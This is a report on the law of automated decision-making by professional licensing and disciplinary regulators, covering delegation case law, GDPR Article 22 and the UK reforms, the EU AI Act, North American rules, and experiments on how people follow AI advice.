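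In *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, struck down this arrangement. It held that agencies can normally delegate decisions to subordinates unless Congress indicates otherwise, but that they need affirmative evidence of authority to delegate to an outside body, public or private. The court reasoned that delegating to outsiders makes it less clear who is accountable, and that outsiders may pursue their own goals.

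An agency can still use outside help if it makes the final decision itself. It can set another body's approval as a reasonable condition of its own, pay someone to gather facts, or take advice. It cannot "rubber-stamp" someone else's decision and call it advice, and a vague claim that it had final authority does not make an unlawful delegation lawful.

The court discussed two earlier cases that are close to professional licensing. In one, a federal board that certified actuaries for pension work accepted a pass in a private society's exam instead of its own. In the other, a federal agency hired a contractor to survey psychiatric treatment centres but kept the final decision on certifying them. Both arrangements were lawful. The computer-adaptive exams that some licensing bodies use resemble the actuaries' exam because an algorithm determines who passes, but the licensing body has chosen to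 require the exam. Software that checks whether an application is complete resembles the contractor's survey.

A triage tool that closes complaints is harder to defend. The D.C. Circuit objected that the FCC had let the states define the relevant markets and apply the legal standard to them. A vendor has a similar role if it decides what counts as "high risk" and sets the score below which a complaint is closed. Letting complainants ask for a review afterwards might not cure this. The FCC had also offered to hear from parties who disliked a state's decision, but it had not promised to answer them.

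The FCC argued that the states knew their local markets better, but the court did not engage with that claim, as Stephenson (2023) notes in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*. It cared more that the body Congress had chosen should take responsibility. By the same reasoning, a board also could not defend an unauthorised delegation by proving that the vendor's tool is more accurate than its staff.

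Stephenson, a Harvard law professor who once clerked for the judge who wrote the opinion, thinks the FCC might have succeeded with a small change. It could have had the states send it reports and recommendations, then made an explicit decision each time, even if it accepted most or all of them. He says the ruling's weak point is that it is hard to know when an agency that keeps accepting advice has become a rubber stamp.

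Unlike a state commission, software is not a legal body, so a court might regard it as the board's own equipment, especially if the board chose the settings. A federal ruling about a federal agency also does not control how state courts read a state licensing statute. But the concern about accountability still applies if neither the board nor its staff can explain why the tool closed a complaint.

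### A letter that nobody had decided to write

In Australia's best-known case on automated decisions, Mr Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. The request went to Mr Celantano, an officer authorised to exercise some of the Deputy Commissioner's powers in the Deputy Commissioner's name.

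In December 2014, after speaking to Pintarich and his accountant, Celantano entered some information into a computer template. The system generated a letter and sent it without Celantano reading it. In the letter, the Taxation Office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" an estimated interest charge. That was almost A$318,000 less than the balance on Pintarich's account. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The Taxation Office later told him it had issued the letter in error, and in 2016 it cancelled only a very small part of the interest.

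In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Pintarich argued in the Federal Court of Australia that the Taxation Office had already decided in his favour and could not decide again. All three judges agreed that the Office's letter to him naturally meant that a lump sum payment would settle the whole debt, but they ruled against him by two to one.

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision on the interest needed both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter was an outward expression, but Celantano had not reached a conclusion about the interest. He mistakenly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair and might make official letters less reliable, but thought the situation was unlikely to arise often.

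They also accepted that their test would not suit every issue. In an earlier case, two organisations had applied to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. The local council implicitly refused one application by granting the other, even if nobody had thought about the refusal.

Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano was doing his job, had the necessary authority and had deliberately caused a letter to be sent. Kerr reasoned that if Celantano had dictated a letter, received it back with a mistake and signed it unread, the Taxation Office could not have disowned it. Kerr doubted that such cases would stay rare, because agencies increasingly combine human and automated work. He thought the legal idea of a decision had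 to take account of decisions made without human thought. The High Court refused permission for a further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018).

In this case, the majority's test protected the agency that had failed to exercise human judgement, even though the test seems to defend such judgement. A nursing regulator's system might automatically send a nurse a letter renewing her licence despite an unresolved health concern in her file. If no authorised person had considered the renewal, the regulator could argue that it had never renewed the licence, even after she had worked for months in reliance on the letter. Kerr's approach would hold the regulator to its letter unless it had a lawful way to correct the mistake. This would protect people who rely on fully automated letters, but it would also somewhat weaken the human role by making it easier for a regulator to treat those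 letters as decisions.

The mental-process test can also be met with little thought. A case examiner who reads "close: low risk" and agrees has reached a conclusion, though it may have taken only a few seconds. *Pintarich* would help to show that an entirely automated outcome was not a decision, but it does not establish how much thought an official must give to a recommendation. The 1936 *Morgan* ruling is more useful on that question because it requires the official to consider the evidence.

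The two countries' cases also treated evidence of an official's thinking differently. In *Pintarich*, the officer's testimony about what he had and had not decided helped the agency win. In the 1941 *Morgan* case, the US Supreme Court thought the Secretary should not have been questioned about his thinking at all.

### Statutes that let the computer decide

A legislature can avoid the problem in *Pintarich* by passing a law that treats a computer's output as an official's decision. The Federal Court of Australia heard no argument about such a law, but Kerr cited section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011 as an example. That section allows computer programs to make decisions that count as a government agency's own. Under a law like this, the agency has made a decision even if none of its staff has thought about the case.

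Under a deeming law, a program's decision legally counts as the official's, but it can still be unlawful. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, an automated system must meet the usual standards of legality, fairness, rationality and transparency. If a licensing statute deemed a program's refusals to be the registrar's, an applicant could still object that the program had ignored relevant evidence, but could no longer win simply by proving that the registrar had never seen the file. A regulator that wants to keep human authority has more reason to be wary of such a clause than of the software, because the clause removes the legal need for a person to decide.

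In 2023, an Australian royal commission found that Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, was unlawful, and recommended legislation on automated decisions. Australia has been considering a general law since then. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarised a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In July 2026, the government named a framework for federal agencies' use of automated decision-making as one of its AI safety priorities (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*).

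On 7 September 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people when they had used automation to determine an outcome, and would let humans override a computer's decision (*Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). According to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still consulting on its own framework. So by September 2026, more than three years after the royal commission, Australia still had no general statute on automated government decisions.

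A narrower change takes effect on 10 December 2026, when privacy policies will have to include key details about the use of automated decision-making, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025). None of these changes would directly determine the powers of Australia's health-profession boards, which work mainly under state and territory laws.

### The draft General Medical Council Order

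The UK could address this question in the draft General Medical Council Order 2026, which would replace most of the Medical Act 1983. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Reforming the General Medical Council legislative framework* (2026) explains how the Order would allocate authority.

The GMC's registrar would maintain a single register and would have to register any applicant who met the standards. Software can do some of the checks, such as confirming an exam result or an insurance certificate. But the standards would also cover professional performance, conduct and ethics, and someone has to judge whether an applicant with a troubled employment record meets them. The registrar could also choose whether to give restricted registration to applicants who met every standard except experience.

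Case examiners would also keep their role, since the proposal would let the Professional Standards Authority ask for revisions of the decisions they make.

The GMC could delegate many of its functions, though not its power to make rules, and the Health Act 1999 sets further restrictions. It would remain responsible for any function it delegated and could still exercise that function itself. The GMC therefore could not blame a contractor for a badly run service. But a regulator can be fully responsible for a decision that no person made, so this responsibility does not show that anybody considered the evidence in a particular case.

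The department's explanation of the delegation rules does not mention software or automated decisions. The draft also contains a general power to do anything "incidental or conducive" to the GMC's functions. That power could easily cover buying a tool to organise complaints, but it would be a weak basis for letting the tool close them, because a general power to support a function does not expressly permit a machine to perform it.

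The Department of Health and Social Care published the draft order on 24 March 2026, and the consultation was still open in May. The UK and Scottish Parliaments must both debate and vote on the order before it can become law. Most of its provisions would then take effect only after the GMC had consulted on new rules. Ministers intend to use the order as a model for the regulators of nurses, midwives and several other health professions, so a gap on automation could carry over to their statutes.

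### Telling advice from delegation

The cases suggest a practical test for decisions that require judgement. No court has stated it in this form, and data-protection law has its own test of human involvement.

1. Did an authorised person make a decision in this case before the outcome took effect?
2. Did that person consider the evidence on which the outcome depended, and not only the tool's output?
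3. Was that person free to reach a different result, and willing to do so if the evidence called for it?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the regulator has delegated the decision to the software, even if a person signed the letter, and needs a statute that allows this. If only the third answer is no, a person may have looked at the case but has fettered their discretion, which can also make the decision unlawful.

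If all three answers are yes, the person has kept the decision, and such cases differ only in how the tool contributed. The table applies the test to a complaint about a surgeon.

| What the tool provides | What the Assistant Registrar does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A flag showing two earlier complaints | Reads all three complaints and decides that together they justify an investigation | The tool's output is evidence |
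| A recommendation to close | Reads the complaint and the clinical records, looks for reasons to investigate, finds none and closes the case | The Assistant Registrar adopts a recommendation after review |
| A list of 400 complaints marked "close", including this one | Approves the whole list with one click | The regulator has delegated the decision in fact |

The regulator might defend the one-click approval by arguing that it made the real decision earlier, when it chose the tool and set the cut-off. That argument could work for a rule that leaves no discretion, such as rejecting applications that arrive without the fee. It is much weaker for complaints to the GMC, which by law must consider every concern.

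The test is whether officials consider the evidence and decide each case themselves, regardless of how often they agree with the tool. An Assistant Registrar who reads every file may meet it while accepting 99% of the recommendations, because many complaints to the GMC fall far below the threshold. Rejecting 10% of the recommendations at random to look independent would not meet it, because the official would not have considered the evidence in any of the cases.

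## When does the law treat a human's involvement as meaningful?

An Assistant Registrar who closes 400 complaints with one click may break data-protection law as well as the rules on delegation, which govern who may use a statutory power. Data-protection law protects people whose personal data an organisation processes. In the EU and the UK, it applies to public bodies, including professional regulators, as well as companies, and it gives people extra protection against significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

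### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as refusing or suspending a licence clearly does. The article allows such decisions only when a contract requires them, when the person explicitly consents, or when EU or national law authorises them and safeguards the person's rights. A regulator will usually need authorisation in law, because it has no contract with the doctors it disciplines and a doctor who fears for her licence is in a poor position to refuse consent.

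A regulator might try to get around the word "solely" by letting software score a complaint, having an employee act on the score, and calling the result a human decision. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency at its centre.

A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her its data on her and erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. If only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of the score, and the lender could not explain it because it lacked the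 information.

The CJEU closed the gap by treating the score as the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An insufficient score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", according to a passage quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. The court also worried that organisations could get round Article 22 if the law treated the score as only a preparatory step, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. It read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they never invoke it (Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*).

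The ruling sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court took its account of the lenders' habits from the referring court. A dispute about a different score would therefore depend much more on evidence of how staff use it than on whether the organisation calls it "advisory".

### A complaint score that staff nearly always follow

Suppose a regulator in an EU country buys a tool that scores complaints from 0 to 100. Triage staff investigate nearly every complaint above 70 and close nearly every one below that. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the score seems to count as the decision, even though an employee enters each outcome.

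The comparison is inexact because SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, and neither could or would explain the score to OQ. A regulator that runs its own tool can't use that separation to justify failing to explain a score, so that part of the court's reasoning matters less. The concern about getting round Article 22 still applies, because an employee who follows every score protects the professional no better than a lender that does the same protects a loan applicant.

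Whether triage has a serious enough effect is less certain. Unlike an applicant who has been refused a loan, a doctor under investigation hasn't yet lost anything the regulator grants, because she keeps her licence. The regulator could therefore argue that the significant decision comes later, after people have looked at the evidence. The doctor could reply that an investigation can damage her reputation and cause her to lose work. Her case would be much stronger if staff used the score to choose whom to put forward for interim suspension.

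Article 22 offers less help when the tool wrongly marks a serious complaint as harmless, which is already the hardest kind of error to detect. The doctor has no reason to object when the regulator closes such a complaint. The patient who made it would have to argue that the closure significantly affected her and that it was a decision about her, even though the tool was mainly assessing the doctor.

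As with delegation, a high agreement rate doesn't settle whether a human's involvement is meaningful. Suppose staff close 980 of the 1,000 complaints that the tool marks "close". If colleagues who read the same files without seeing the scores would close 975, the tool has changed very little. If they would close only 900, the score is probably responsible for about 80 closures. The agreement rate is 98% in both cases, but the second is much closer to SCHUFA.

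In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €825 million under Article 22 over automated decisions to suspend and deactivate drivers, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Uber has appealed. Its process suspended drivers who had low customer ratings or were suspected of fraud, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. A regulator that automatically suspended nurses because of the number of complaints against them would be doing something similar.

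No human assessed the drivers' cases, so the fine does not establish how much review would have been enough. The National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making – Lessons (To Be) Learned* (2026) advises that a nominal review, or routine approval of a system's recommendations, is unlikely to suffice.

### The UK's replacement for Article 22

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. According to Inside Privacy, a blog from the law firm Covington, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

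Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this definition must consider how far the decision depended on profiling, which means automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, such as their reliability or performance at work. PRONE-HP, the Australian score for predicting complaints, is clearly profiling. If a UK regulator relied heavily on such a score, that would weigh against a finding of meaningful human involvement, but it would not rule one out. UK courts do not have to follow SCHUFA, because the CJEU decided it after Brexit, but the profiling clause could lead them to a similar result.

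Article 22C allows solely automated significant decisions if the organisation provides four safeguards. It must give people information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. If software refuses a nurse's application and an official reconsiders it when she objects, the regulator has provided human intervention, but the original refusal was still solely automated because no human was meaningfully involved in making it.

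Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare whether particular cases have meaningful human involvement. A minister could settle a doubtful case either way, including by declaring that a fairly light review is enough.

### Files full of health records

The rules are stricter for special category data, which includes data about health, ethnicity, religion and sex life. Many disciplinary files contain such data. A complaint about a surgeon contains the patient's clinical records, and a complaint about a nurse's drinking may contain the nurse's own clinical records.

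Article 22B applies to a significant decision based "entirely or partly" on this data, so a regulator can't avoid it by pointing out that most of the file is about something else. It prohibits a solely automated decision unless one of two conditions is met:

- The decision is based entirely on data that the person has explicitly consented to the organisation using.
- The law requires or authorises the decision, or a contract makes it necessary, and the processing also meets the GDPR's test of substantial public interest.

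A doctor under investigation is unlikely to consent, which leaves the second condition. Protecting patients is clearly a public interest. Legal authority is harder to establish, because Article 22B requires the law to authorise "the decision" but has no express requirement that the law authorise a machine to make it. A regulator could argue that its ordinary power to close complaints is enough. Even if this succeeded under data-protection law, the regulator could still lose under the public-law rules on delegation.

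Routine licence renewals can be simpler, because Article 22B does not apply if a program checks only that a pharmacist has paid the fee and completed the required training. The article does limit what the regulator may automate if the renewal form also asks about her health and the program uses the answer to refuse her.

Parallel rules apply to organisations that process data for law enforcement, and these may matter to a regulator that prosecutes people for practising without a licence. Such organisations can withhold the safeguards for certain reasons, such as to avoid obstructing an investigation, but only if they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

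### What the reviewer has to do

The UK statute does not explain what makes involvement meaningful. The ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026 does, in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making). It lists five things that the human should do or have:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
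- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based.

The list is not exhaustive, and the reviewer should apply it to every decision about a person. The ICO rejects occasional spot checks. If an official reads 5% of the complaints that a tool recommends closing, the other 95% have no meaningful human involvement. Organisations should also record how the human took part.

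The review must come before the organisation applies the decision to the person. For an interim suspension, somebody has to consider the case before the doctor stops work. Even a review the next morning would be too late. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement, so having chosen the tool and its cut-off would be a weak defence of one-click approval.

A human can make a decision by setting a simple rule that a system then applies. In the ICO's example, a business decides which payment cards to accept and a system turns the others away. A licensing system that rejects applicants who score below 20 for "reliability" does more than apply a rule, because it has to evaluate each person to produce the score.

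The draft also counts approving or refusing a licence as a legal effect and lists professional standing among the interests that may make a decision significant. Most decisions to grant, refuse or remove a licence would therefore be covered if no human took a meaningful part. The draft doesn't directly address decisions to open an investigation.

In one ICO example, an attendance system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement. Clocking-in times are easy to check, but a case manager who receives a score of 83 based on hundreds of features of a complaint cannot check it in the same way and would have to assess the complaint itself.

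The articles already bind UK regulators, but these criteria, which explain the articles' most important phrase, are still in draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) expected the final guidance that summer, but the ICO's *List of guidance in development* later gave winter 2026. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the previous version will stay available until the new one replaces it. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions will follow, which Arnold & Porter do not expect to take effect before 2027.

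### Decision support in name only

Many organisations believe they already meet the standard. In a government survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations that use AI said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported, and the survey did not test whether the checks changed anything.

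The ICO looked more closely at recruitment, working with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Inside Privacy reports that many described their tools as decision support, but the evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement. The employers took part voluntarily, and the work did not concern professional regulation. But sifting thousands of job applications is much like sifting thousands of complaints, and a regulator that calls its triage tool "decision support" could be making the same mistake.

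AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task on their own, make the mistake easier. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) summarises the current expectations that the ICO set out in October 2026, when it asked for evidence about agents. The ICO expects organisations to look at the whole workflow, because human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions is not necessarily meaningful. For example, an agent might choose which earlier complaints to retrieve, summarise them, score the new complaint and draft a closure letter. An official who reads only the summary and the letter reviews the end of this process, but the agent may already have determined the outcome by leaving out an earlier complaint. The ICO recommends logs that let the organisation reconstruct what happened.

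The UK rules also offer limited protection, even when everyone follows them. EPIC, an American privacy group, criticised the draft guidance for addressing an "extremely narrow" area, because it covers only significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. Once a case examiner's involvement is meaningful, the safeguards in Article 22C no longer apply, even if a risk score influenced the result. The professional is still protected by the rest of data-protection law and keeps any right of appeal. But the regulator has an incentive to describe its human review generously, because the description determines whether it has to provide the safeguards.

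### Does the EU AI Act cover licensing and discipline?

The EU AI Act instead regulates systems according to their intended use. If a use is high-risk, Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to overlook problems the machine fails to flag. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

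Adding a human reviewer does not remove these duties. A system can be high-risk even if a person formally makes the final decision, as the National Law Review article notes. Under the GDPR, by contrast, enough human involvement takes the decision outside Article 22.

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and neither professional licensing nor professional discipline is among them. A regulator's tool would have to fit under another heading:

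| Annex III heading | Argument for including a regulator's tool | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Employment and access to self-employment | Without a licence, a doctor or lawyer cannot work, alone or for an employer | Doubtful: the listed uses concern recruiting and managing workers, and a regulator does neither |
| Education and vocational training | Software may grade a licensing exam or look for cheating | Possible, especially if a training institution runs the exam |
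| Essential public services and benefits | A public authority decides whether somebody qualifies for a licence | Unlikely: a licence is not public assistance |
| Administration of justice | A tool may help a disciplinary tribunal apply the law to the facts | Possible if the tribunal is a judicial authority |

The last heading matters in countries such as Germany, where special professional courts hear disciplinary cases against doctors and lawyers. A tool that helped those judges assess facts would be much more likely to count as high-risk than one that sorted complaints for a medical chamber. A hospital that used AI to discipline its own doctors could fall under the employment heading, but a regulator that later used AI to review the same conduct might not.

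The Act therefore probably doesn't cover most triage and licensing tools, including those that most influence which professionals a regulator investigates. Where it does apply, regulators have until 2 December 2027 to prepare, because the requirements for Annex III systems were postponed from August 2026, according to the National Law Review article.

### Canada and the American states

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has the plainest requirement that a human decide. Federal departments must rate each system's impact on a four-level scale. At levels III and IV (high and very high impact), the process must include specific points for human intervention, and a human must make the final decision. A decision to take away a professional's livelihood would probably fall at one of these levels.

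But the directive binds federal departments, and in Canada the provinces regulate most professions. The Ontario College of Pharmacists, whose records Morris and Spittal used for their risk score, does not have to follow it. A provincial college could easily write the same rule into its own policy, but the rule would still leave open how carefully the human must look at the case before making the final decision.

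New York's LOADinG Act is closer to professional regulation because it concerns state agencies. The State Education Department licenses most professions in New York, and the Department of Health handles misconduct by doctors. The version of the Act the governor signed in December 2024 restricted agencies' use of automated systems in decisions that materially affect people's rights or welfare, unless trained people who understood the system reviewed its work and could change the result. That wording would readily cover a decision to revoke a licence. In early 2025, the legislature amended the Act and shifted its focus to a public inventory of automated tools. The 2024 wording is still a useful definition of meaningful review, but it may not state a New York board's present duties.

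Under other state laws, professional regulators can easily fall outside a rule on human review. California's privacy regulations define human involvement strictly. The person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. The regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. The regulations apply only to businesses, so they do not cover the Medical Board of California.

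The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, requires state agencies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, but it contains no general duty of human review. Under the Act, the Texas Board of Nursing would have to disclose a chatbot that answered applicants' questions, but not a triage score that only its staff saw.

### What each regime requires of the reviewer

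The table compares the rules on the person who reviews an AI output. "Not stated" means the rule does not address the point. Only the first two rows clearly bind professional regulators in their territory, and the UK row describes draft guidance.

| Regime | Authority | Competence | Information | Timing | Power to change the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22 and SCHUFA | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | If the person draws strongly on a score, the score can itself be the decision |
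| UK: Article 22A and the ICO's draft guidance | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | The data and factors behind the decision | Before the decision takes effect, in every case | Real ability to influence the outcome |
| EU: AI Act Articles 14 and 26, from December 2027, high-risk systems only | The organisation must give overseers the necessary authority | Competence, training and awareness of automation bias | Enough to understand the system's limits and interpret its output | While the system is in use | Can disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system |
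| Canada: federal directive, levels III and IV | A human makes the final decision | Training in how the system works | Not stated | At set points in the process and at the final decision | The human decides the result |
| New York: LOADinG Act as signed in 2024 | Authority to intervene | Training and an understanding of the system's risks and limits | Not stated | Not stated | Can approve, deny or modify the decision |
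| California: privacy regulations, businesses only | Authority to make or change the decision | Knows how to interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | Not stated | Can change the decision after analysing the information |

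## What do experiments show about people who decide with AI advice?

A reviewer with all the authority and training that the ICO's draft guidance describes can still follow bad advice. Experiments can measure how often that happens, because the researchers know which advice is wrong and can compare people who saw it with people who did not. None of the experiments below took place at a professional regulator, but the closest involved civil servants, benefits caseworkers and judges.

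### Following a machine or following a stereotype

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested for automation bias and for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits one's existing beliefs or stereotypes. Participants assessed teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants received the prediction from an algorithm and others from a human expert.

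Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias, meaning that participants did not follow the algorithm more than they followed the expert. But participants could still have followed both kinds of advice too often. For a regulator, the result suggests that a wrong recommendation from software may be about as persuasive as a wrong memo from an investigator.

A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. This pattern did not appear in a third experiment, with Dutch civil servants. That experiment was run shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm that Dutch authorities had used to police childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and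 Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Civil servants may also be less prone to selective adherence than the public, and the results don't show which explanation is right.

Selective adherence would be hard to notice in professional discipline. Suppose a tool flags 100 Black nurses and 100 white nurses as high risk, and its flags are right equally often for both groups. A case manager acts on 90 of the flags against Black nurses but 70 of those against white nurses. A test of the tool would find no bias, and the case manager's overall agreement rate of 80% would look unremarkable. The regulator would find the problem only by comparing how often the case manager overrode the flags for each group.

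### Overseeing a tool that discriminates

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a biased tool. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers against the clock and to play a game in which they could repay or keep money lent by another player. This gave the researchers a real measure of how each person would perform as an employee or a borrower. They then trained tools to predict that performance. The "fair" version ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" version used both and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly.

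In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 had the fair tool and 477 had the generic one. The researchers warned those with the generic tool that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed the grade the tool gave each applicant for gender and nationality, so the bias was visible.

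The professionals followed the generic tool as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. The fair tool removed that preference, but the generic tool led them to discriminate against women and made them less likely to choose Italian applicants. The fair tool did not reduce nationality bias.

All this happened even though the professionals often ignored the advice. When a tool rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice. So a low agreement rate doesn't prove that oversight is working. A reviewer can reject many of a tool's recommendations and still make decisions that reflect its bias, if the rejections have little to do with that bias.

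Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people showed selective adherence, meaning they followed the generic tool more often when it shared their preferences. Their measurements only weakly support this, because the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with either tool as with none. The generic tool seems to have added its own bias to the professionals' without making theirs stronger.

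The professionals also had a financial reason to accept the tools' recommendations. Their payment depended on the performance of an applicant they had chosen, and the generic tool was more accurate than the other, at about 91% against 85%. Most of them would have earned significantly more by accepting every recommendation from either tool. Regulatory staff receive no such payment, but they work for an organisation with targets. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the tool. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Commission, concludes in its summary of the study that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

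### Caseworkers with a chatbot

The tools in these experiments made simple predictions, whereas a language model gives advice in fluent sentences, often with reasons. The person receiving the advice may also know the subject well. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with caseworkers at American non-profits who help people claim benefits such as food stamps. The caseworkers answered questions about eligibility, some of them with suggestions from a chatbot whose accuracy the researchers varied.

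On easy questions, which caseworkers usually answer correctly without help, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. For example, if 75% of caseworkers could answer a question on their own, only about 25% would still get it right after seeing a wrong suggestion. Many caseworkers presumably knew the answer and gave it up. This suggests that regulators can't rely on experienced officials to catch even obvious mistakes.

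The caseworkers also rejected correct suggestions, so their own accuracy stopped keeping pace as the chatbot became more accurate. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau". The caseworkers lacked a way to tell good suggestions from bad ones, so telling staff to be more sceptical would help them avoid bad suggestions but also make them reject more good ones.

Such a tool can still help a great deal. The Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, which covers a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot of a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles, reports that the chatbot improved accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains in the most difficult cases. Wrong suggestions, however, did serious damage where caseworkers knew most.

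Newer models still make wrong suggestions. In Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which tests models on questions about food stamps, the best model scored 76.93% in October 2026. Staff using a leading model for this kind of work would still have many errors to catch, although the score is not comparable with the caseworkers' results because the tests may differ.

### Judges with a chatbot

Judges are more like a disciplinary tribunal than caseworkers are, and a much larger experiment took place in Pakistan's trial courts. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 judges to three groups:

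- 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and linked to about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, together with a course of six lectures on how to use it.
- 180 judges received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 judges received only the general course.

Judges who took the course on JudgeGPT used it about four times as much as judges who took the general course. Court districts with more JudgeGPT-trained judges resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals per resolved case fell slightly.

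The judges' writing also improved slightly, according to a language model that compared each judge's opinions from before and after the experiment. Two Pakistani lawyers checked some of these comparisons without knowing which opinion came first. Their combined assessment matched the model's 70.6% of the time, and they agreed with each other 73% of the time.

These results are good evidence that a chatbot can help judges work faster, but poor evidence about oversight, because Mehmood and colleagues did not measure whether judges noticed when JudgeGPT was wrong. Appeals can miss such errors, since a losing party has to spot the mistake and pursue it. A well-written judgment can also rest on a false premise. A regulator would learn even less about triage from appeals, because the professional has no reason to challenge a wrongly closed complaint.

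The training also led judges to use the chatbot more for improving text and producing summaries, and less for answering open-ended legal questions. Mehmood and colleagues regard this as safer, since answers to open questions are harder to verify and more likely to contain fabrications. They are probably right about invented case law, but a judge who reads a summary of the record can still miss what it left out, and the omission might not show up in either the appeal rate or the quality of the prose.

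### When the tool is better than the reviewer

Individual experiments differ so much that averages across many of them are useful, if interpreted carefully. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis.

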